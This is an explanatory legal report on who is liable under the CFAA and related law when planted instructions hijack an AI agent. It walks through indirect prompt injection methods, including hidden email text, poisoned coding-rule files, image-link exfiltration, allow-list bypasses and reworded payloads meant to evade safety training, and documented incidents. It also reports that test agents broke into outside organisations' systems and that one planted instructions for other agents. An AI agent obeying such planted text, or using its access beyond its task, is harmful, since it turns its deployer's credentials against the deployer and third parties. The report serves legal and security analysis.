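# Legal responsibility when planted instructions make an AI agent break into a computer

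## How planted instructions make an AI agent break into computers

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks by reading files, browsing the web, sending messages or running code. Companies give such agents access to mailboxes, source code and customer databases. An attacker who has no way into those systems can try to use the agent instead, by placing text in an email, web page or file that the agent will later read. If the agent acts on the text, it may use the passwords and permissions its owner supplied to copy data out to the attacker (exfiltration) or run the attacker's code. Security researchers call this method indirect prompt injection. This report calls the attacker's text planted instructions, and an agent that is carrying them out a hijacked agent.

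Several people and companies might be legally responsible for the break-in. Besides the attacker, they include the user, who gave the agent its task, and the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work and gave it credentials. They also include the vendor, which builds and sells the agent, and the model developer, which trained the agent's language model and is sometimes also the vendor. The main federal hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a Cornell Policy Review article, Khanna argues that the statute doesn't cover planted instructions, because the attacker never enters the victim's system and the agent that does enter has permission to be there. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on what happens inside the agent.

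### From a sentence to a tool call

An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in text and produces a continuation, with an ordinary program that carries out actions such as opening a file or sending an email. At each step, the program assembles a text from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the user's request, and whatever the agent has read and done so far. The model's output is either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it, such as a file to open or an address to write to. The program executes the call under the deployer's credentials, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. A single task may take dozens of rounds.

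Suppose an employee asks an AI agent for a summary of the morning's mail. The model outputs a call to the mail tool, and the program fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input. One message contains an instruction in white letters on a white background. An employee who opened the message wouldn't see the instruction, but the extracted text has no colour, so the model receives it in the same stream as the employee's request. If the model then outputs a tool call that matches the planted instruction, the program will usually execute it like any other, because the call is correctly formatted and comes from the expected model.

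Older software had a related weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a name or an address, and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. Language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. Vendors add tags to that stream to show which parts come from the vendor, the user or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train models to take the tags into account, but this learned behavior can fail.

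*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, examined that failure and is summarised by Willison (2026). It found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on the tag around it. They mistook outside text for their own private reasoning when it was written in the same style. When the researchers reworded such text to remove the style but keep the meaning, a change a human reader would barely notice, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

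The last step, from text to command, is easiest to see in coding editors, where the agent has a terminal and can run almost anything on the developer's machine. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two of these editors, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in *Your AI, My Shell*. They planted instructions in files of coding rules, which tell the editor how to name files or which libraries to prefer. Developers often download such files from strangers. The researchers assumed that the attacker could alter the rule file but had no other contact with the victim. They counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the attacker's command while working on an ordinary request from the developer, such as building a web app.

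Liu and colleagues built 314 payloads covering 70 known hacking techniques, drawing realistic commands from an open-source library that security teams use to rehearse intrusions. They removed words such as "steal" and "adversary", which might have set off the models' safety training, and presented each command as routine technical preparation. The editors ran the commands in 41% to 84% of trials, depending on the set-up, though vendors report far lower rates for the models of 2026. In one demonstration, Cursor displayed a message that it would look for API keys (the passwords that programs use with one another) and send them to an outside server for debugging, then tried to do so. Anyone reading the screen could have stopped it, although the researchers had turned off the step in which the user confirms each command. They say developers frequently do the same to save time.

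### What falls outside the term

A jailbreak is text a user enters to try to make a model drop its restrictions, such as a ban on giving drug recipes. Jailbreaks exploit much the same weakness as planted instructions, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell demonstrated role confusion partly on jailbreaks. But a jailbreak involves no outsider, and the user knows what the text is for.

False data can also do damage without containing an instruction. If a forged invoice gives the wrong bank account and the agent pays it, the agent has done its user's task on bad facts, as a clerk might have. False data is harder to distinguish from planted instructions when outside text legitimately contains directions. Software packages, for example, come with setup notes that a coding agent is supposed to follow. Willison imagines a package whose notes list an ordinary-looking preparatory step that downloads a data-stealing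 program. He could not see how any version of auto mode, the automatic permission check in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, would catch it. This case seems best classed with planted instructions, because an attacker wrote the directions and the agent follows them, even though nothing in them visibly departs from what the user wanted.

A harder case came up in August 2026, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive and then run code that loads a standard software component. The archive contained a malicious file with the same name as another component that the first one needs, and the computer ran the malicious file instead. In a few runs, the agent noticed and tried to shut the malicious process down, but auto mode blocked the clean-up. Willison first reported this as prompt injection. He corrected this three days later, after a reader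 pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website, and now describes it as a "confused environment" attack. Because the attack relied on a file in the agent's surroundings, it is closer to an ordinary malicious download, and a lawyer who needs to show that the attacker sent a command would have less evidence.

Agents can attack computers even without outside interference. In July 2026, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute unsuccessfully attacked real people and organisations while trying to solve a security exercise. One of them planted instructions aimed at other coding agents in a public software project.

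### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also tell it which file to use for its debugging output. One customer named a file in that directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them, although the customer had no right to touch the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program with wide permissions that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but it had no way to check whom the compiler was writing for.

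An AI agent is a deputy of this kind, but it is much less strict about how it takes instructions. Hardy's customer at least had an account on the machine and a proper place to type a file name. Someone who plants instructions has no standing with the agent, yet can ask in plain language for anything its tools allow. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, points out to companies in an *AI & LAW* column for the Korean news site iNews24 that a successful login shows who is acting, but not whether the company allowed the work. Lee gives the example of an agent summarising a business partner's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list. The agent then uses only accounts and permissions that the company validly gave it.

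An agent with wide permissions can be misused even without hidden instructions. Around the start of June 2026, reports emerged that hackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to attach a new email address to them. The attack used no hidden text, and Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection. But the bot was still a confused deputy, because it could run the whole account-recovery process and did so for people with no claim to the accounts.

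### Documented hijackings

The simplest cases involve email assistants. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that let a single incoming email extract confidential data the assistant could access. Microsoft fixed it. In January 2026 Willison described a similar leak in Superhuman, an email application with a built-in assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction in one untrusted message caused the assistant to submit the content of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an online form that the attacker controlled. The assistant did this without a tool for sending data, by producing an image link with the stolen text in its address. The application leaked the text when it tried to load the image. Superhuman treated the flaw as a high-priority incident and fixed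 it.

Running code is more serious than leaking text. In March 2026 the security firm PromptArmor reported an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake. A user asked the agent to review a public software project whose description had planted instructions at the bottom. The agent followed them, downloading a program from the attacker's address and running it. Snowflake had a list of harmless commands that the agent could run without human approval. The attack command began with one of these and contained the dangerous part inside it, so it ran without approval. Snowflake has since fixed this as well.

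A real attacker succeeded against Cline, a coding tool. Cline used an agent to sort the problem reports that members of the public filed on its project page. The agent could run commands, and its input included the title of each report. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a suitably worded title would make it install a package containing his code. The agent had no access to the credentials Cline used to publish new versions, which should have limited the harm. But it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that did have them, and an intruder could steal the credentials by tampering with that store. Khan reported the flaw privately, but Cline did not deal with the report promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a doctored version of the product. As Willison recounted in March 2026, the doctored version only installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on users'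 machines. The attacker could have used the same access to do something much worse. Cline withdrew the version.

Attackers also plant instructions on the web for any agent that happens to read them. Khanna, citing an April 2026 report by the security firm Forcepoint and press coverage of it, lists hidden comments in web pages that direct agents to leak credentials, a payment link with full directions for a $5,000 transfer, and commands to delete backups. These examples show that people are attempting such attacks, but they are weaker evidence of harm, since finding instructions on a page does not establish that any agent followed them.

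The largest theft involving a victim's own AI tool is harder to classify. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance published its own account on 3 November, and Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) sets out the sequence of events. In September someone posing as a recruiter persuaded a Binance engineer to download an "assignment" onto a work computer, and malicious code in it ran during setup. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to reach an internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised the computers of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used one colleague's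 computer and the other's stolen credentials to launch the theft.

Binance's account lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques but does not explain how they made the tool act, so it is unknown whether planted text hijacked it. The attackers already controlled an engineer's computer, and may instead have given the tool orders directly, posing as the engineer. Ori Segal, head of the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element and that the other steps were classical and needed no model. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Until it says more, the theft is good evidence that attackers can use an internal agent to move between machines, but it does not show whether planted instructions were involved.

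### One attack, five parties

The legal questions are easier to follow on a fixed set of facts. Take a trading company, D, the deployer. It runs an agent that it bought from vendor V, and inside the agent is a language model trained by developer M. D has connected the agent to its mailbox, its file store and one of its servers. It has also given the agent D's login to an ordering system that belongs to a supplier, S. An attacker, A, sends D an email with hidden text. One of D's employees, the user, asks the agent to go through the morning's mail. The agent reads A's message and, with no one at D approving the individual steps, does three things:

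1. It sends D's own files to A.
2. It runs a command that installs A's code on D's server.
3. It uses D's login to copy customer records from S.

A has no passwords and never connects to D's server or S's system before the agent follows the instructions in the email. The employee wanted a summary. D gave the agent every permission it used, though for other purposes, and S gave D the login so that D could place orders.

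The acts differ in whose computer and whose data they affect. Sending the files affects only D's data, which the agent had full permission to read. Installing the code changes D's machine and gives A a foothold there. Copying the records involves accessing the computer of a company that never bought an agent, never dealt with V or M, and may not know that software is using D's login. Superhuman's leak resembles the file theft, and the Snowflake and Cline attacks resemble the installation of code. None of these cases quite matches the copying from S. Cline is the closest because the intruder obtained credentials for an outside publishing service, but he used them himself, whereas in the example the agent does the copying.

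### Kinds of liability and degrees of fault

In a criminal case, a prosecutor acting for the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean prison or a fine. In a civil case, the injured party sues, usually for money, and in an American court generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. One event can create both criminal and civil liability, and the CFAA contains both criminal penalties and a civil right to sue. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing.

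Prosecutions and civil claims tend to have different targets. A is the obvious person to prosecute, but may be abroad or, like the intruder at Cline, anonymous. S still has its loss, and may find it easier to sue D, V and M, which are companies with known addresses and perhaps insurance. Much of the legal argument is therefore about how much fault lies with businesses that did not intend to take part in the attack.

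Lawyers grade fault by state of mind, or mens rea. The usual American scale comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute adopted in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. The scale has four levels, and lawyers often use "intent" to cover the top two.

| Rung | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (purpose) | The person wants the result | A writes the hidden text in order to get D's files |
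| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result, wanted or not | A manager at D sees the agent copying S's records, understands what is happening, and lets it run |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a serious and unjustified risk | A manager at D has read that this agent follows hidden text in emails, and connects it to S's system anyway with no safeguard |
| Negligence | The person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have | No one at D ever considers what a hostile email could make the agent do |

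A manager is reckless if they saw the danger and went ahead, and negligent if they should have seen it but did not. Serious hacking offences mostly require a more culpable state of mind than negligence, so carelessness alone will seldom make someone guilty of one. Negligence matters chiefly in civil cases, where a company can have to pay damages if it breaches a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay without being at fault. Some of the law on defective products works this way, so an injured party may be able to recover damages from V or M even if neither was careless.

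## Access: who enters the computer when a hijacked agent acts

The main offence in the CFAA is section 1030(a)(2), which covers breaking into a computer to obtain information. In a civil claim, the victim has to show that:

1. the defendant intentionally accessed a computer;
2. the defendant had no authorization to do so, or went beyond it;
3. the defendant obtained information that way;
4. the information came from a "protected computer"; and
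5. the conduct cost one or more people at least $5,000 within a year.

A prosecutor needs only the first four for the basic offence. The fourth is rarely in dispute. The 1984 version of the law protected only government machines and computers holding national security or financial data, but since 1996 it has covered any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce. In practice, that includes almost any computer connected to the internet, including D's server and S's ordering system. Arguments about hijacked agents are mostly over access and authorization.

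The statute does not define access. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a case mainly about authorization, the Supreme Court took the word to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a file, folder or database. That reading works well enough when a person sits at a keyboard, but when software enters the system, a court has to decide whose entry it was. With an AI agent there are several candidates, because the user, the deployer, the vendor's servers and an attacker can all influence what it does.

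### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading decision on AI agents is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), issued on 4 August. In it, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the American West, considered whether an AI company accesses a shop's computers when its agent shops there for a customer.

Perplexity released Comet in 2025, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's.

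Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. It wanted Comet to identify itself through the user-agent string, a line of text that can show that an agent is using the browser, so that Amazon could block the Assistant. Perplexity chose not to do this. The two companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

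Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026, after describing the matter as a close call, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant until the case is decided. In her view, Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had spent far more than $5,000 on staff time to detect and block Comet. The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, and then set it aside.

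Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that any intent the Assistant had was the user's. Amazon replied that the Assistant navigates the store on its own and that Perplexity's servers send it instructions, so its actions are Perplexity's.

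Each side had a precedent, and the judges thought neither fitted well. Amazon relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotional campaign, it caused messages to be sent to users' friends within Facebook, and it continued after Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable, but its opinion was mostly about authorization and assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity relied on Meta v. BrandTotal (2022), which concerned a browser extension that logged what users saw on Facebook and sent it to BrandTotal. The trial court found no access to Facebook's computers, because the extension collected only data that Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more, since it moves around the site.

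The judges therefore turned to the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. They read "whoever" as meaning a person, citing a dictionary and a statutory definition that includes companies. The definition comes from the federal firearms laws, an unusual source, but this did not affect the outcome. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That ruled out the Assistant as the one who accessed Amazon, but left open whether Perplexity, a company, had done so by using the Assistant as its tool.

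On the facts before them, the judges decided that the user, with the Assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not. Perplexity might receive screenshots and send instructions, but doing so did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The opinion explains only briefly why the user's request counted for more than the instructions from Perplexity's servers, and commentators have stressed different parts of it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Tool or Intruder* (2026), emphasizes that the user's browser transmitted the data and that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose technical description of Comet the court adopted, attributes the result to the fact that the user operates the tool. The two explanations lead to the same answer for Comet but to different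 answers for a hijacked agent.

The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil CFAA cases, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. Even if Amazon's reading was reasonable, it would have extended the statute well beyond its purpose of preventing hacking. It might also have made criminals of ordinary shoppers, because if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who switched on the Assistant could be guilty of conspiring in the break-in or aiding it.

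The judges deliberately kept the decision narrow. They ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on access, and sent the case back to the trial court without deciding the questions of authorization or loss. They left open whether, on a different record, Perplexity might be found to enter Amazon's servers through its control of the Assistant, and whether it might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as torts (civil wrongs). They also expected the law to change as the technology does. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, an article for the technology news site Techdirt, comments that a person does the accessing and that the hard part is working out which person.

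### Whose entry is it when the user asked for something else?

In the running example, D's employee asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, not for any of the three things the agent did. Perplexity could argue that the Assistant had no intent apart from what the user directed it to do, but nobody could argue that about an agent carrying out A's instructions.

When the agent copied S's records, who accessed S's system depends on what counts as access. If access depends on the route the connection took, D accessed the system, because the connection came from D's computers and used D's login, and A's computer never connected to S's. If access depends on who operates the tool, A's position is much worse, because the agent was following A's directions when it copied the records. The judges' remark about control was meant for Perplexity, but it fits a hijacker better, because A chose the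 task, whereas a vendor's servers supply the steps for a task the user chose.

A could answer that this control is weak. Someone who takes over a computer with a remote-control program sees the screen and can correct mistakes. A wrote one email, which the agent might have ignored, and had no way to steer the agent once it began. The Ninth Circuit did not say how much control is enough, so without contradicting its decision, a court could rule either way on whether A was the person who accessed S's system.

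V and M are further from access than Perplexity was. V's servers may well run the model and send its output to D, much as Perplexity's servers did for Comet users, but V didn't choose the task and never connected to S. D is a more plausible candidate, because as a company it counts as a "whoever" and it deliberately connected the agent to S's system. But D set up that connection to place orders, and it would be a stretch to say that D or the employee intended this particular entry. Under the formula that "the user accesses", the employee would have entered S's computers by asking a question about email. The word "intentionally" should prevent a conviction, but then it seems that nobody has committed the offence, because A, who did intend the intrusion, didn't make the connection.

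The difficulty is smaller for the code on D's server. Once A's program is running there and A connects to it, A is plainly inside D's server, and the prosecutor needs to mention the agent only as background. The difficulty is greater for D's files and S's records, because A only receives what the agent sends. A might cite BrandTotal, which also received data that other people's computers had already obtained, but the comparison is weak. BrandTotal's extension recorded pages that users were opening anyway, while the agent fetched S's customer records only because A told it to.

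### The duped third party

Two years before the Comet decision, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, set out what amounts to A's best defence. Their paper covers prompt injection in general, including attacks by a user who types the hostile text directly. They argue that when the instructions are planted, the unsuspecting user, not the attacker, accesses the computer or exceeds authorized access, and does so unintentionally, having been "merely duped". They think this would limit liability under section 1030(a)(2) and the provisions on unauthorized access that causes damage or loss.

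A's own contact with D's computers is an email to an address that exists to receive email, which supports the argument. Albert and colleagues discuss Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011), in which a union's email campaign disrupted a company's network. The appeals court allowed a claim for damage to go ahead but rejected the claims that depended on unauthorized access, because the company had not adequately alleged that the union lacked permission to email it. Sending a message to an open mailbox is therefore unlikely to count as a break-in, whatever the message contains. Khanna's argument that the attacker never enters the victim's system starts from much the same observation.

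Albert and colleagues see a reasonable case for applying the CFAA to both direct and indirect injection, despite the objection. They also sketch their own theory for attackers who plant text in data that a company will use to train a model. Because such an attacker knows how the text will be used, one could say that the attacker intends to access the model and that the benign user is "simply a tool or conduit". They call the theory novel and doubt that a court would accept it.

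Criminal lawyers have used this idea for centuries, though it may be new for language models. The objection is persuasive only if the same person must make the entry and have the guilty intent, which federal criminal law doesn't require. The paper's analysis of indirect injection leaves out the provision that deals with this.

### Crimes committed through an innocent agent

The usual illustration is a poisoner who gives a nurse a bottle of poison labelled as medicine. The nurse unknowingly gives the patient a fatal dose. The poisoner, who intended the death, is guilty of murder, just as if he had given the dose himself. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, in an old sense of "agent" unrelated to AI.

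Under federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal, or main offender, if the act would be a federal offence when "directly performed by him or another". Congress added the provision in 1948. A revision note, printed with the section in the U.S. Code's *Principals* (2011), explains that it was meant to remove all doubt about the guilt of people who cause an essential element of an offence through "an innocent agent or instrumentality" while deliberately not performing the final act themselves. That describes A fairly well. The word "instrumentality" helps a prosecutor because it suggests that Congress did not have only human intermediaries in mind.

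The neighbouring provision on aiding and abetting, § 2(a), is less suitable. The Congressional Research Service, in *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020), explains that § 2(a) requires two guilty parties, a main offender and an accomplice, whereas § 2(b) works when only one person is guilty. Under § 2(b), a prosecutor must prove both the intent that the underlying offence requires and a purpose of causing someone else to carry out the act. The offence must also be complete, so A would not be guilty under § 2(b) if D's agent had ignored the email, although the CFAA separately punishes attempts.

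Courts have applied the rule when the person used to commit the offence was only doing their job. In United States v. Lee (2010), which the Congressional Research Service quotes, a man got a state licensing office to issue a fraudulent identity card and driving licence. The Ninth Circuit held that it was irrelevant whether the clerk who produced the licence had joined in the fraud or was an innocent pawn. The court's current model jury instruction, *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))* (2025), is general enough to cover A's case. Under it, someone who causes an indispensable element of the offence may be guilty as if they had committed that element personally.

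If A had typed in D's login and copied S's records in person, A would plainly have accessed a protected computer intentionally and obtained information. That would be an offence if the access was also unauthorized. A caused the same thing to happen by sending the email, and wanted it to happen, so A is punishable as though A had been at the keyboard. It doesn't matter that the agent isn't a "whoever", because the test under § 2(b) is whether the act would be an offence if a person had performed it.

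A defence lawyer could still object that many of the decisions refer to causing "another person" to act, and that the Ninth Circuit has now said an agent is not a person. This doesn't seem to help A. If the agent is only a tool, then either A used it and accessed S's system directly, or D used it and was the innocent party through whom A committed the offence, and a prosecutor can argue both.

A might also argue that D's agent had a valid login from S and A did not. Courts have applied § 2(b) to a comparable problem. In *United States of America v. William Ruffin* (1979), the Second Circuit considered a law against misusing anti-poverty funds that applied only to people connected with an organisation receiving the money. The court held that an outsider could still be guilty by causing an innocent person who had that connection to do the forbidden act. Congress had also added the words "or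 another" to § 2(b) in 1951, and the Senate committee wanted to reach people who were incapable of committing the offence themselves. So A does not escape liability merely because only D's agent was in a position to act. Whether D's login made the entry authorized is a separate question that § 2(b) doesn't resolve.

The Ninth Circuit did not discuss § 2(b) in the Comet case and had no reason to, since nobody suggested that Perplexity had deceived its users. Its only reference to complicity was the warning about criminal charges against shoppers. That warning does little to help A, because the shoppers in the judges' example only wanted help with shopping, while A wanted to take data from a stranger's computer, which is what Congress passed the statute to stop.

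### A tricked employee and a malicious program

Two older kinds of attack show how the rule might work. In one, A telephones a clerk at D, pretends to be a manager, and asks the clerk to log in to S's system and email the customer list. The clerk uses a valid login and believes the request is genuine. This is very close to Lee, and a prosecutor could easily argue that A caused the clerk's access.

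The hijacked agent, as a confused deputy, resembles the clerk in most respects. But the clerk, though unaware that anything is wrong, means to log in to S's system, whereas no human being at D means to log in when the agent does. This would be a problem if the intermediary had to supply the intent in "intentionally accesses". An appeals court decision quoted by the Congressional Research Service, United States v. Hornaday, suggests that the intermediary need not. The decision describes § 2(b) as designed for a defendant who supplies the intent, and perhaps other elements, while getting someone else to supply at least one more.

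In the other attack, A emails a program disguised as an invoice. An employee opens it, and the program uses the employee's saved password to enter S's system. Again, A's computer never connects to S, and the employee is the one who starts the program. Yet it is natural to say that A broke in using the program. The courts took a similar view early on, when they upheld Robert Morris's conviction for releasing a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine. Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reprints the case.

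A hijacked agent also differs from malware, which is A's own tool and does what A wrote. The agent belongs to D, has D's permissions, and contains a model that has to interpret A's text before anything happens. D's ownership shouldn't matter much, because an attacker who types commands into the victim's own software is still the one giving the commands. The model's interpretation is more troublesome. The agent falls somewhere between a malicious program, which leaves nothing for anyone else to decide, and a tricked clerk, who decides based on false information. Its decisions may be hard to trace back to what A wrote.

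### When the agent chooses the means

A criminal court must be satisfied that the defendant caused the act. Generally, another person's free and informed decision can break the chain of causation, while an act done in ignorance does not. A court that regards an AI agent as a tool would not treat its output as a person's decision, so the agent's choices could not break the chain as a human accomplice's might. But A must also have caused the act wilfully, which may be harder to prove the more the agent works out for itself.

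Suppose A's email names S's ordering system and lists the records to copy, and the agent carries out the steps as written. Causation is no harder to establish here than with malware. Now suppose the email instead asks for every customer list the agent can reach. A has never heard of S, and the agent discovers for itself that D's login opens S's system. A still seems to have caused the access, just as someone who releases a worm causes it to enter machines they didn't individually choose. A wanted customer lists, didn't care whose computers they came from, and left the agent to work out how to get them.

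In the third version, the email asks only for D's files. While collecting them, the agent comes across S's login, tries it, and copies S's records without any suggestion from A. One can say that A set the agent going and that the entry wouldn't have happened otherwise, but it is much less convincing to say that A intended or wilfully caused an entry into S's system. A would still be liable for taking D's files, if that was an offence, but perhaps not for copying S's records.

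The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that agents plan and adapt as they go, and may pursue an assigned goal by methods that nobody anticipated or authorized. The firm says that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the CFAA, but that the question is more complex when an agent does it. Masnick gives two examples from July 2026, in which agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems. He thinks it is misleading to call the agents rogue, because they were using any available means to pursue a goal they had been given.

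Those agents are harder cases than the running example because no outsider had hijacked them. Any guilty mind would have to be found among the engineers who set the test. When an agent follows planted instructions, someone wanted a break-in and wrote down what was to happen. The agent's freedom to choose its methods then mostly affects how far A's responsibility extends.

It may also affect proof. Albert and colleagues warn that when a model behaves unexpectedly, it can be very difficult to tell whether an injected prompt caused the behaviour or it emerged from the model itself. They were discussing lasting damage to a model, but D's investigators could face the same difficulty over a single session. They can use a log to establish that the agent read A's email before it entered S's system. They have better evidence that the email caused the entry if the agent's tool calls closely match the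 email, or if the agent does the same thing when they rerun the task but behaves normally when they leave the email out.

It matters less that planted instructions often fail, as some did even in Liu and colleagues' tests. An attacker who sends a hundred fraudulent emails and fools one recipient has still caused that recipient to act. It also doesn't help A if an employee at D approves the agent's command. An employee who doesn't understand what they are approving is another innocent agent. If the employee does understand, A is still liable, because courts apply § 2(b) to defendants who work through guilty intermediaries as well as innocent ones.

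### Why a civil claim is harder

S may want compensation more than a conviction, and § 2(b) does not obviously help it sue. The provision makes a person "punishable", which is the language of criminal law, while the CFAA's civil remedy, in section 1030(g), is available "against the violator". The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress has never passed a general statute on civil aiding and abetting, and that courts don't presume that a victim who can sue an offender can also sue the people who helped. Trial courts disagree over whether the CFAA imposes civil liability for aiding and abetting.

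S could reply that A is more than a helper. If D and its employee are innocent, A is the only offender, and "violator" is a natural word for the person the criminal law would punish as the principal. This seems right as a matter of common sense, but it requires a civil court to borrow a rule from the general part of the criminal code, and a judge who takes lenity seriously might decline.

Courts have also reached much the same result by reading "access" to include getting someone else to do it. In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the airline alleged that several travel websites used outside companies to collect data and buy tickets on the part of its site that requires an account. The defendants argued that only the hacker who enters a computer can be a "violator", unless the hacker is the defendant's employee or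 otherwise under its control. The judge disagreed and listed more than ten decisions in which courts had accepted, or were prepared to accept, that a defendant is liable for directing, encouraging or inducing someone else's unlawful access. In some of them, the court had said that inducing another person to enter a computer is itself "access".

Several of the decisions are quite close to A's case. In Teva Pharmaceuticals v. Sandhu (2018), the defendants were outsiders who had reached the company's computers through its own employees. In Binary Semantics v. Minitab (2008), an employee of the claimant had likewise entered a computer at the defendant's direction. A did something similar from outside D, but used an AI agent instead of an employee. According to the National Law Review, the Ninth Circuit held in United States v. Nosal, a criminal case, that a person whose permission has been revoked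 cannot get around the statute by going through a third party. The same court had remarked in Power Ventures that enlisting a third party does not excuse liability.

None of this was about software, and the people induced were mostly employees or contractors who knew they were using a computer for someone else. A would argue that a program can't be "induced". The Delaware judge's reasoning suggests a reply. He thought it very unlikely that Congress wanted to make a company liable for inducing an employee to break in but not for inducing an independent contractor to do so. It would be just as strange to hold A liable for deceiving D's clerk but not for deceiving the software that had taken over the clerk's work.

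The Comet decision makes the argument a little less secure within the Ninth Circuit. The judges insisted on asking who had entered the computer, and they resolved doubts against liability. A trial judge in California could therefore be cautious about treating the sender of an email as someone who accesses a third company's database. But the judges did not reject the inducement cases, and they distinguished Power Ventures without questioning its result. The decision is not binding outside the Ninth Circuit.

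The inducement cases help S much less in a claim against D. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware discussed a New Hampshire decision, Doe v. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center (2001), in which a patient sued a hospital because one of its doctors had looked at her records without authorization. The hospital was not liable because the doctor had broken its rules. The Delaware judge took this to mean that a principal isn't liable when it neither knew of the violation nor took part in it. Some courts have held employers liable for anything an employee does within the scope of the job. Those courts would still have to decide whether software has a job in that sense, and whether copying a supplier's customer records on a stranger's orders could fall within its scope.

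The CFAA's requirement of $5,000 in loss is another practical obstacle. In the Ryanair case, a jury found against Booking.com, but the judge overturned the verdict. According to *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, he excluded expenses such as customer service staff and could attribute only $2,457.72 of loss to Booking.com. In the same opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware (2025) restated its earlier ruling on indirect liability. Ryanair appealed over the loss, and Booking.com asked the higher court to hold that it had never violated the CFAA, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed a brief in the appeal. S would probably reach $5,000 more easily, since the cost of investigating a theft of customer records counts towards the total and such investigations are expensive.

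### "Causes to be accessed"

California's computer crime statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, avoids much of the question of who entered the computer. It applies to any person who knowingly and without permission accesses or "causes to be accessed" any computer, system or network, and it lets victims sue. Its definition of access goes beyond entry to include causing input to, or data processing with, a computer's logical, arithmetical or memory functions. Similarly, a British offence begins when a person causes a computer to perform a function.

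Under that wording, S would not need § 2(b) or the inducement cases, because A caused D's agent to enter S's system. It would not matter whether the agent is described as a tool, an employee or something new. S would still have to prove that A acted knowingly and that the access was without permission.

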